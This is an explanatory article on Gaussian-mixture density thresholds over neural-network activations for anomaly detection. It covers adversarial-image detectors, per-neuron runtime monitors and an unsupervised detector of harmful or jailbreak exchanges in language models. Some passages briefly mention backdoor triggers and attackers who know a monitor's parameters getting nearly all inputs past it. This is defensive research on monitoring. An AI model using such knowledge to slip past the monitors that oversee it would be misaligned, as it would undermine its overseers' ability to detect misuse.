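# Gaussian mixture models for anomaly thresholds on neural-network activations, and why density is an unreliable sign of normality

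## Activations, Gaussian mixtures and density cut-offs

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from what is normal, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary ones or the sound of a failing bearing in a factory. Examples of anomalies are usually scarce, and new ones may not resemble old ones, so most methods learn from normal data alone. A common method fits a probability distribution to the normal data and flags any new observation where that distribution has low density. For a neural network, the data can be its activations, the numbers it computes internally, and the distribution is often a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of several bell-shaped distributions. This method is old, simple and requires little computation, but a better fit does not always fix its failures, because the density at a point is an imperfect guide to whether the point is normal.

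The idea predates modern deep learning. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued that unfamiliar inputs are an important source of errors when trained networks are in routine use, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, built up a Gaussian mixture from examples of a system's normal states and used a threshold on it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. More recently, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted Gaussian mixtures to the internal states of six language models as one of several ways to detect harmful exchanges without training on any.

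### Activation vectors

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. The activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Each input to the network produces one such point, and an activation detector models how the points from many inputs are distributed.

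Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token from layer to layer, with every layer adding to it. A text of 500 tokens therefore has 500 vectors at each layer, so one must also choose which to use. For each exchange, Chen and colleagues kept only the vector at the last token of the model's response, at a single layer somewhat past the middle. In the three models with about 8 billion parameters, that vector holds 4,096 numbers.

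Raw inputs are often a poor basis for detecting anomalies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a white cat whose photograph is closer, pixel by pixel, to a photograph of a dog than to those of other cats. A network trained to sort images has learned features more useful than pixel values, so its activations may place the cats together. The hope is that the activations of an unfamiliar kind of input will then lie away from those of familiar inputs.

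Activations may also reveal tampering. Someone can alter an image by amounts too small to see, or plant a trigger during training that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain code word appears. In both cases the input looks ordinary, but the network's activations may be unusual. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tries to detect something harder to see from outside, which is a model using a faulty shortcut where it would normally reason correctly. Checking the model's answers is not enough, because the shortcut sometimes gives the right one.

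A detector can set limits on each neuron separately, as *RangeAD* (Hinkamp et al., 2026) does. A mixture model assigns a density to the whole activation vector, so it can also detect unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

### Density and probability

An activation is a continuous quantity, so the probability that it takes any exact value is zero. A fitted distribution instead gives each point a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Multiplying the density by the size of a small region around the point gives approximately the probability that an activation falls in that region.

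A narrow curve can have a density above 1 because the area under it must equal 1. Suppose a unit's activation follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The density at the mean is 1/(0.1 × √(2π)), or about 3.99, but the probability of an activation between −0.01 and 0.01 is roughly 3.99 × 0.02, or 8%.

With thousands of dimensions, densities can become extremely large or small. For 4,096 independent units of this kind, the density at the centre is about e^5667. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, it is about e^−3764. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't store either number, so software works with logarithms (natural logarithms throughout). A log-density of −3,764 can be judged high or low only by comparing it with the log-densities of other points under the same model.

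### The mixture and how to fit it

One Gaussian has one peak. Normal activations may form several groups, for instance one for each kind of input, and a mixture gives each group its own Gaussian. Pang and Li (2022), in *On the Connection of Generative Models and Discriminative Models for Anomaly Detection*, set out the standard formula, which for m components is

p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂ N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + … + wₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ)

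x is an activation vector with d numbers, and p(x) is the density at x. N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) is the density of the k-th Gaussian, or component. Its mean μₖ is its centre. Its covariance Σₖ is a d-by-d table that records how far the component spreads along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The weight wₖ is the component's share of the data. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.

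Maximum likelihood fitting finds the weights, means and covariances that make the observed normal data as probable as possible. If each data point were labelled with its component, we could just compute the mean and covariance of each group. The labels are missing, so the usual method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between guessing them and using the guesses to update the parameters.

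1. Choose m and pick starting values, typically by running a simple clustering method and taking its cluster centres as the means.
2. For each data point xᵢ and each component k, compute the probability rᵢₖ that the component produced the point. This is wₖ N(xᵢ; μₖ, Σₖ) divided by p(xᵢ).
3. Update the components, counting each point in proportion to those probabilities. The new wₖ is the average of rᵢₖ over all points. The new μₖ is the average of the points weighted by rᵢₖ, and the new Σₖ is their covariance around it, weighted in the same way.
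4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

If two one-dimensional components have equal weight, means of 0 and 4, and standard deviations of 1, a point at 1 gets a probability of 0.982 for the first component and 0.018 for the second. In the next update, the point therefore counts almost entirely toward the first mean.

The fitting procedure settles on a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit, but different starting values might have led to a better one. It can also fail when a component shrinks onto a single data point. The component's standard deviation then approaches zero and its density at that point approaches infinity, so the likelihood grows without limit. *Gaussian mixture models*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, warns of this problem when there are too few points per component. The usual remedy is to add a small constant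 to every variance.

EM uses all the components it is given, so m has to be chosen separately. One can compare values of m by the likelihood they give to normal data held out of the fitting, or by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes models with more parameters. BIC equals q log n − 2 log L, where q is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood, and lower values are better. The scikit-learn documentation notes that, in theory, BIC recovers the true number of components only with a great deal of data that came from a Gaussian mixture, which is not guaranteed for activations.

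Chen and colleagues instead tried 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 components and kept the number that best separated safe from unsafe examples. They fitted the mixture only to safe data, but choosing the number of components this way requires unsafe examples. An operator facing a new kind of anomaly would have no examples of it, so their results probably slightly overstate how well the method would detect one.

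The form of the covariance matters as much as the number of components. A full covariance lets each component be an ellipsoid of any shape and tilt, but requires about 8.4 million numbers per component at 4,096 dimensions. A diagonal covariance keeps only the 4,096 variances and assumes that coordinates are uncorrelated within a component. A shared covariance, called "tied" in scikit-learn, gives all components the same shape and tilt, so only their centres and weights differ.

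The amount of data usually determines whether to use full or diagonal covariances. Chen and colleagues had about 165,000 safe vectors per model for fitting. An even split among 100 components gives each about 1,650 vectors, but an invertible full covariance in 4,096 dimensions needs at least 4,097. They used diagonal covariances, which keep the fit stable but leave out real correlations between dimensions. If the detector then fails, the missing correlations may be the cause.

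### Distance, and the advantage of tight components

The logarithm of a single component's density has three parts:

log N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½ log det Σₖ − ½ Dₖ(x)²

The first part is the same for every point and every component. The last part contains the Mahalanobis distance Dₖ(x), whose square is (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ). Dₖ(x) is the distance from x to the component's mean, measured in standard deviations along each direction of the component's spread. In one dimension it is |x − μ|/σ.

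Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second point is farther because its activations move in opposite directions, which is rare under this correlation. A diagonal covariance ignores the correlation and would give both points a distance of 1.41.

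Many detectors fit one Gaussian to all the data and use the Mahalanobis distance alone as the anomaly score. With a single component, the middle term is the same for every point, so ranking points by distance is equivalent to ranking them by density, but the two rankings can differ when there are several components.

The middle term contains the determinant of the covariance, det Σₖ, which measures how much volume the component fills. For a diagonal covariance, it is the product of the variances. A tight component has a small determinant, which raises the density because the term has a minus sign. Suppose two components in two dimensions have equal weights and centres far apart, and one has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction while the other has 1. The density at the tight component's centre is 100 times that at the broad component's centre. It falls to the broad centre's density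 about three standard deviations out, and only 1% of the tight component's samples lie at least that far out. A sample that is unusual for the tight component can therefore have the same density as one at the centre of the broad component.

The effect of spread on density grows quickly with dimension. At 4,096 dimensions, a component whose standard deviations are all 1% smaller than another's is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ times as dense at its centre, a difference of 41 in log-density. Raising a component's weight from 1% to 50% adds only 3.9. The density of a group of inputs may therefore depend much more on how tightly they cluster than on how many there are.

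### The density cut-off

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace the standard rule to Bishop. The rule flags an input x as an anomaly if p(x) < τ. The cut-off τ is set so that a chosen share of normal data, called the tail mass, falls below it. At a tail mass of 1%, one normal input in a hundred triggers a false alarm.

In practice one sorts and counts. Suppose ten held-out normal inputs have these log-densities, from lowest to highest:

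−41.2, −33.0, −30.5, −29.1, −28.4, −27.9, −27.0, −26.2, −25.8, −24.6

For a tail mass of 10%, exactly one of the ten values must fall below the cut-off, so the cut-off can be −33.0 or any lower value above −41.2. For 20%, it moves up to −30.5. Ten points are too few to set a 1% cut-off. With 10,000 points, the 1% cut-off goes just above the hundredth-lowest value, and chance still shifts the true rate by about 0.1 percentage points either way. The points used to set the cut-off should not be the ones used to fit the mixture, because fitting raises the density at those points.

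A larger tail mass makes the detector miss fewer anomalies but wastes more of people's time on false alarms. emlearn's *Anomaly Detection*, a guide for programmers of small devices, recommends using labelled normal and anomalous examples to set the cut-off when both are available. Otherwise, people often use a histogram of scores to pick a cut-off by eye that includes most of the normal data.

A correctly set cut-off gives the chosen false-alarm rate only on new data from the same source. Chen and colleagues set a cut-off at 5% false alarms for one of their own detectors, which scores inputs by distance to the nearest cluster centre rather than by density. On harmless inputs from two datasets not used in the fitting, the detector flagged between 12% and 92%, depending on the language model.

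The rate can differ between groups of normal inputs even when it is 5% overall. On Llama 3 8B, 98 clusters held at least ten safe inputs. The same detector's cut-off flagged none of the safe inputs in 71 of these clusters and more than half of them in another 7. The counting procedure doesn't prevent a density cut-off from being just as uneven.

### Scoring a detector

At a given cut-off, a detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its catch rate is the share of anomalies it flags. Suppose we add three anomalies with log-densities of −52.0, −31.5 and −26.5 to the ten inputs above. With the cut-off at −33.0, the detector catches one of the three and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Raising the cut-off to −30.5 catches a second anomaly but increases the false-alarm rate to 20%.

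The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots catch rate against false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. The AUROC equals the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score, here minus the log-density, than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, pairing each of the 3 anomalies with each of the 10 normal inputs gives 30 pairs. The anomaly at −52.0 is less dense than all ten normal inputs, the one at −31.5 is less dense than eight, and the one at −26.5 is less dense than three. That makes 21 of the 30 pairs correctly ordered, an AUROC of 0.70.

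AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when every practical cut-off performs badly. The mixtures that Chen and colleagues fitted show how far AUROC and performance at a cut-off can diverge. Their unsafe examples were hateful language, requests for harmful content, and attacks designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the results are averages over these three categories.

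| Language model | Numbers per vector | Components | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1,536 | 50 | 0.780 | 34% |
| Ministral 8B | 4,096 | 10 | 0.881 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 10 | 0.906 | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 100 | 0.942 | 64% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 2,880 | 10 | 0.925 | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2,816 | 100 | 0.861 | 62% |

Llama 3 has a higher AUROC than Ministral but a much lower catch rate. If false alarms can't exceed 5%, Ministral is easier to monitor, and comparing the models by AUROC would give the wrong answer.

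These are respectable numbers for a method fitted without unsafe examples, and on Qwen3 and GPT-oss the mixture had the best AUROC of all the unsupervised detectors. Density clearly carries some information about what is normal. But the mixture's extra peaks may not have helped much. Averaged over the five larger models, its AUROC was 0.903, against 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean. A simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples caught between 88% and 96% at the same false-alarm rate.

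### The assumption behind the rule

A target false-alarm rate does not by itself justify flagging low-density points. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, there are infinitely many ways to cut off 5% of a distribution. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, flagging everything more than 1.96 from the mean gives a 5% false-alarm rate, but so does flagging everything between −0.063 and 0.063, where the density is highest.

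The second rule looks like a bad one because it would accept nearly every anomaly. Ruff and colleagues formalize this intuition. Among all regions that hold 95% of the normal data, the region of highest density has the smallest volume, so it leaves the most room outside for anomalies. This is a good reason to choose that region if anomalies are spread evenly over the space, but a weaker one if they cluster in particular places.

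The fitting and the choice of cut-off use no anomalies, so neither step takes account of where anomalies fall. A detector can miss them because the mixture fits the normal data poorly, the cut-off is in the wrong place, or the coordinates put the wrong points in dense regions. Even without these problems, it can miss anomalies that fall where normal data are dense. Using a density cut-off assumes that the lower the density at a point, the less likely the point is to be normal. Pang and Li observe that users of the rule usually leave this assumption unstated.

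## A mixture for each class to detect adversarial images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image plus a small disturbance chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* that people can hardly see the disturbance, yet the classifier may give its wrong answer with high confidence.

*Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* (Zheng and Hong, 2018) proposed I-defender, one of the simplest detectors built on Gaussian mixtures. It models a classifier's activations on natural (untampered) images and rejects an image whose activations have low density. Zheng and Hong fitted it without adversarial images.

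### Fitting and rejecting

I-defender works as follows.

1. Train the classifier as usual, then run all its training images through it.
2. For each image, record the activations of the fully connected hidden layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before.
3. Group the activation vectors by class and fit one Gaussian mixture to each class with EM.
4. Choose a density cut-off for each class.
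5. When a new image arrives, take the class that the classifier predicts and compute the density of the image's activations under that class's mixture. Reject the image if the density is below that class's cut-off.

A classifier with ten classes therefore needs ten mixtures and ten cut-offs. Zheng and Hong left out the convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, because their activations depend on where things appear in the image.

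Each class needs its own mixture because an adversarial image may not be unusual overall. Suppose an attacker gets a classifier to label a photograph of a cat as a dog. The activations may still be fairly ordinary for a cat, so a single distribution over all classes might accept them, but they are probably unusual for a dog. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) hypothesize in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* that an adversarial input is typical of its true class and anomalous for the predicted one.

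The separate cut-offs are useful because classes differ in how widely their activations spread, and a density that is normal for a broad class can be rare for a tight one. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) used the features of one image network to compare the covariances of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that they differed by more than chance would produce. A class with more variance than average in one dimension also tended to have more in the others, so the differences add up across dimensions in the log-density.

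Zheng and Hong also give a reason why a disturbance too small to see should show up in the activations. A unit sums its weighted inputs, so many tiny changes can add up if each has the right sign. Suppose a unit has 784 pixels as inputs, with weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.14.

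### Results on digits and clothing

The first tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The adversarial images were made with one network and used against another whose details the attacker didn't know. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each pixel by the same amount in a single step. When that amount was 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), I-defender's AUROC was 0.993 on MNIST and 0.985 on Fashion-MNIST.

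People can easily see a change of 0.3, so the results for smaller changes are more informative. Zheng and Hong compared I-defender with Defense-GAN, which searches a trained image generator's possible outputs for the one closest to the input and flags the input if the two are far apart.

| Change per pixel | I-defender, MNIST | Defense-GAN, MNIST | I-defender, Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN, Fashion-MNIST |
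|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.775 |
| 0.2 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.940 |
| 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

I-defender's performance drops much less as the change to the image shrinks, which fits the argument that small changes to the pixels grow as they pass through the network. Zheng and Hong also estimated that Defense-GAN took more than a hundred times as long as I-defender.

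These were easy conditions for a mixture, though. The attacked network's only fully connected layer was its ten-unit output layer. If Zheng and Hong fitted the mixtures there, they had only ten dimensions to model.

### Two cut-offs on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Here the attacker knew everything about the classifier, a 34-layer network, but nothing about the detector. Zheng and Hong tried two sets of cut-offs, one keeping 95% of the natural training images and the other 99%.

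Besides FGSM, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and two iterative attacks, which take ten small steps instead of one. One iterative attack limits the change to any single pixel, and the other limits the total change. The last column gives results for a supervised detector, a small network trained on adversarial images from the attack in the first row. All scores are in percent.

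| Attack | Classifier's accuracy under attack | I-defender keeping 95% | I-defender keeping 99% | Supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, limit per pixel | 13 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 98.2 |
| Iterative, limit on total | 11 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| FGSM | 28 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 69.0 |
| DeepFool | 25 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 49.3 |
| Iterative, limit per pixel, weaker | 30 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| FGSM, weaker | 46 | 85.0 | 87.6 | 49.3 |

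The supervised detector is excellent on the attack it was trained for and on a closely related one, but no better than guessing on half of the listed attacks. I-defender never matches the supervised detector's best results, but its scores stay between 74 and 91.

The looser cut-off, which keeps 99%, gains about three points on FGSM and DeepFool and loses between two and five on the iterative attacks. Loosening the cut-off accepts more natural images whatever the attack, but it also accepts every adversarial image whose density lies between the two cut-offs. The iterative attacks apparently produce more such images. The better cut-off therefore depends on the attack, which the detector's intended users don't know in advance.

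Zheng and Hong label these scores AUC, the area under the curve. But that curve covers all cut-offs, so the score should be the same in both columns. They probably drew a separate curve for each cut-off, through the single point it provides. In that case, each area is the average of the share of adversarial images caught and the share of natural images accepted.

If so, the table suggests that the 95% cut-off was stricter than intended. On DeepFool, the looser cut-off raised the average by 3.07 points, so the sum of the two rates rose by 6.1 points. Loosening a cut-off can't catch more adversarial images, so the share of natural images accepted must have risen by at least 6.1 points. The 95% cut-off must therefore have rejected at least 6.1% of natural test images, rather than the intended 5%.

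Detection drops when the attacker knows the detector's parameters, in one CIFAR-10 test from about 84 to about 60.

### Setting the cut-off on held-out data

A cut-off that keeps 95% of the training images will usually keep less than 95% of new ones, because both the mixture and the classifier were fitted to the training images. The classifier's activations are probably less scattered on images it was trained on.

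The first effect alone can be large. Suppose a class's activations follow a single Gaussian in 512 dimensions, and we fit a full covariance to 5,000 of them, the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10. The squared Mahalanobis distances of those 5,000 points average exactly 512, but new points from the same Gaussian average about 571, because the fitted covariance partly reflects noise in the sample. A cut-off that keeps 95% of the fitted points falls at about 563 and would reject more than half of new normal inputs. A diagonal covariance is barely affected, because it has only 512 numbers to estimate instead of 131,328.

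The solution is to set the cut-off on natural images not used in training, as Raghuram and colleagues do. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets aside 15% of the training images and chooses a cut-off for each class that rejects 5% of the set-aside images the classifier assigns to that class. On new natural images, the false-alarm rates were 5.6% for CIFAR-10, 5.1% for photographs of house numbers and 5.3% for STL-10. The anomaly score comes from a second network rather than a density, but the procedure would be the same for a mixture.

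Setting a separate cut-off for each class leaves fewer images to estimate each one. The set-aside part of CIFAR-10 has 7,500 images, or about 750 per class, so a 1% cut-off for one class depends on its seven or eight most unusual images. The true rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction by chance. For classes with fewer than 20 set-aside images, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used one cut-off for all classes instead.

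In the published NIPS reviews of *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018), one reviewer asked how Zheng and Hong had chosen the cut-offs for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Anyone using the detector needs a cut-off, although computing an AUROC does not require one. Another reviewer worried that the detector would flag harmless inputs as attacks if they differed from the training data, such as digits in an unfamiliar style of handwriting. Using held-out images from the same source as the training images does not prevent this.

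### When anomalies are rare

When anomalies are rare, even a correctly set cut-off can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one input in 10,000 is an anomaly. A million inputs then include 100 anomalies and 999,900 normal inputs. The detector catches 90 of the anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct.

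For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. It would be hard even to check that a detector had reached that rate, because on average fewer than one of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would set off a false alarm.

AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. Even with an AUROC of 0.993, I-defender's best result on MNIST, about 70 of every 10,000 normal inputs would on average look more suspicious than a random anomaly. Raghuram and colleagues leave out the full AUROC for this reason. They report the area under only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is below a limit such as 20%, and average precision, which reflects how many of the alarms are true.

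A 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable for screening a handful of suspicious files, but probably not for monitoring millions of requests a day.

### Covariances in thousands of dimensions

Raghuram and colleagues object that I-defender's mixtures have trouble modelling the layers of a deep network accurately because the layers have so many dimensions. They did not include I-defender among the five detectors they compared with their own, so they have not tested this objection, but the arithmetic supports it.

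Zheng and Hong also tested I-defender on ImageNet with the classifier VGG19, whose fully connected hidden layers have 4,096 units each. A full covariance for one of these layers contains about 8.4 million numbers, so storing one for each of the 1,000 classes would take 8.4 billion, nearly 60 times the number of parameters in VGG19. ImageNet also has at most 1,300 training images per class, far fewer than the 4,097 needed to estimate an invertible covariance. Convolutional layers can need even larger covariances. The first one in the CIFAR-10 network that Raghuram and colleagues studied outputs 65,536 numbers, so a single full covariance would need 2.1 billion.

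An inaccurate density can still be useful for ranking. On ImageNet, against attacks made with a separately trained copy of the classifier, I-defender scored about 97 and 94 on the two kinds of iterative attack, but only 63 on FGSM. There was little to detect with FGSM, because it lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 71.0% to 70.9%.

Raghuram and colleagues note another problem with detectors that use a single Gaussian per class, since activations in many networks can't be negative. If a unit's activations have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, a Gaussian fitted to them puts 31% of its probability on impossible negative values. Log-transforming the activations before fitting can make them less skewed, but it also changes which points have high density.

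The usual remedies all reduce what has to be estimated, and each gives something up.

**Projection** maps the activations to fewer dimensions before fitting. For their detector, which uses nearest neighbours, Raghuram and colleagues reduced one layer from 8,192 dimensions to 15, after estimating that the activations vary in only about 15 directions around a typical point. A full covariance matrix in 15 dimensions has only 120 distinct entries. But the detector then misses any change in the discarded directions. Principal component analysis, the most common projection, keeps the directions in which normal data vary most, and an anomaly may stand out in a direction where normal data hardly vary.

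**A shared covariance** gives the wrong shape to any class that differs from the average, and **a diagonal covariance** leaves out correlations.

**Regularisation** pulls the estimates toward something simpler, for example by adding a constant to every variance. This makes the covariance invertible but can hide anomalies. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction and an anomaly lies 0.1 from the mean, which is ten standard deviations. Adding 0.01 to the variance raises the standard deviation to about 0.1, so the anomaly is now about one standard deviation from the mean.

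Linderman and colleagues measured how these choices affect detection of out-of-distribution images. They used 512 features per image for CIFAR-10 and 768 for ImageNet. "Near" images resemble the training images, and "far" ones are plainly different. The method already regularises each full covariance by pulling it toward the average over classes.

| Covariance | Numbers to estimate, CIFAR-10 | AUROC near / far, CIFAR-10 | Numbers to estimate, ImageNet | AUROC near / far, ImageNet |
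|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one per class | 1.3 million | 0.906 / 0.935 | 295 million | 0.707 / 0.863 |
| Shared by all classes | 131,000 | 0.898 / 0.924 | 295,000 | 0.793 / 0.927 |
| Diagonal, one per class | 5,120 | 0.891 / 0.909 | 768,000 | 0.806 / 0.909 |

Full covariances work best on CIFAR-10, which has about ten training images per class for every dimension. They are clearly the worst on ImageNet, which has fewer than two, and Linderman and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When they projected the ImageNet features to fewer dimensions, the full version stopped improving beyond 128 dimensions, while the diagonal version did considerably better. The amount of data per dimension is a reasonable first guide to which form of covariance to use.

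### Tests from 2026

Recent tests suggest that Gaussian detectors still work against attackers who don't know about them, but a mixture may be no better than a single Gaussian. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) fitted six standard detectors to AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged each one's AUROC over 16 attacks. On the last hidden layer, the Gaussian mixture scored 0.847, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.917, and a detector that uses the distance to the nearest natural images scored 0.904. When the layer was projected to 16 dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector's score rose slightly, to 0.925.

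Armenta also joined the activations of all the hidden layers into one vector. The mixture's AUROC then fell to 0.176, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The adversarial image had a higher density than the natural one in about 82% of pairs, so a detector that flagged high density would have done quite well.

A bad fit in so many dimensions may explain part of the result, but not all of it, because the nearest-neighbour detector fits no covariance and still fell to 0.165. All six detectors scored below 0.5 on the joined vector, so the choice of coordinates was probably at fault, perhaps because the largest layers outweighed the informative one. The evidence is limited to one network and one dataset, and Armenta took the figures from the tables of older experiments whose underlying scores are lost.

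Distance in activation space can also help detect adversarial images that a classifier's confidence does not reveal. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered so heavily that automated stand-ins for human viewers often fail to recognise them, though the classifier's answer stays the same. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged all of these images, while two scores based on the classifier's outputs flagged almost none.

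Other methods now do as well or better, though the comparisons are rough because the networks and attacks differ. On radiological images, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that a Mahalanobis detector performed well on typical attacks, but was less accurate and raised more false alarms than a method that adds noise to the image. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for a detector that does not use activation density, tested on four attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier.

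Attackers who knew about a Mahalanobis detector got nearly every image past it, both in tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far and in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their own detector to withstand informed attackers. Against attacks that limited the change to each pixel, as the attacks in its training did, it caught 39% to 47% of the adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

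## Allowed ranges for single neurons

Fitting a Gaussian mixture to a whole layer requires estimating how hundreds or thousands of activations vary together. Many runtime monitors, which check a network while it is in use, avoid this by treating each neuron (or unit) separately. They set an allowed range for each neuron in advance, using its activations on normal inputs. For each new input, the monitor counts the activations outside their ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many.

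### Limits on values and on counts

*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple monitor of this kind for image classifiers.

1. Run the training images of each class through the classifier and record the activations of every monitored neuron.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those activations, separately for each neuron and class. The allowed range runs from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ, which holds about 95% of the values if they follow a Gaussian.
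3. When a new image arrives, take the class that the classifier predicts and count the neurons inside their ranges for that class.
4. Raise an alarm if the count is below a cut-off. With several layers, each layer has its own cut-off, and one low count is enough for an alarm.

The monitor needs a cut-off on the count because most normal inputs put at least a few neurons outside their ranges. Suppose a layer has 40 neurons and each range leaves out 5% of normal values. If the neurons were independent, only 13% of normal inputs would have all 40 inside, and raising an alarm when five or more are outside would give a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. But real neurons' activations tend to be correlated. If all 40 always left their ranges at the same time, every cut-off from 1 to 40 would give a false-alarm rate of 5%. Setting the cut-off on held-out normal inputs is therefore safer than calculating it.

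Huang, Heaton and colleagues (2020) describe the same two-step rule in *Improper Neural Network Input Detection And Handling*, a patent application that Amazon filed in 2018. Their detector can be part of the chip that runs the network. In their example, an output is an outlier if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the input is improper if it produces more than 10,000 outliers. The chip can then warn the software application or stop computing.

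This version is cruder because it uses one mean and one standard deviation for a whole layer. If both equal 1, a neuron that normally stays between 0.9 and 1.1 could reach 4 without counting as an outlier. Huang and colleagues also concede that thresholds are hard to choose when the normal outputs have a wide, flat distribution. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the three-standard-deviation range runs from −0.37 to 1.37, well beyond the normal values at both ends.

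Hashemi and colleagues tested their monitor by training classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and using the remaining classes as anomalies. They compared the classifier's four fully connected hidden layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Layers monitored | Neurons | Anomalies caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| Second | 160 | 69.2% | 5.3% |
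| Third | 80 | 73.0% | 5.4% |
| Fourth | 40 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| Last three | 280 | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| All four | 600 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

The 40 neurons nearest the output do much better than the 320 in the first of these layers. Adding the first layer to the other three raises the detection rate by only 0.5 points and the false-alarm rate by 2.3 points. The false-alarm figures are ambiguous because the paper defines the rate as the share of alarms that are false, but also equates it with the Type I error, which is the share of normal inputs flagged.

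Hashemi and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by plotting the activations of twelve neurons. Some fitted the bell curve closely and others only roughly. They considered the fit good enough but suggested Gaussian mixtures as a more precise replacement.

### Separate ranges for clusters

The 2021 monitor's main competitor was a box monitor that Thomas Henzinger and colleagues had published a year earlier. The box monitor sorts each class's activation vectors into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every neuron in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a many-dimensional box, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new vector lies outside all the boxes of the predicted class.

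Clusters preserve some information about which values occur together. Suppose two neurons are both near 1 for half of the normal inputs and both near 5 for the other half. Ranges for the whole class accept the unseen combination (1, 5), but neither cluster's box contains it. However, a single extreme training value can stretch a box a long way. When Hashemi and colleagues matched the two monitors' false-alarm rates, their monitor mostly did at least as well, and clearly better on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

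Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, combined the two ideas by clustering the activation vectors of each class and then giving each neuron a range that covers about 95% of its values in each cluster. A new input passes if enough of its neurons are inside the ranges of one nearby cluster.

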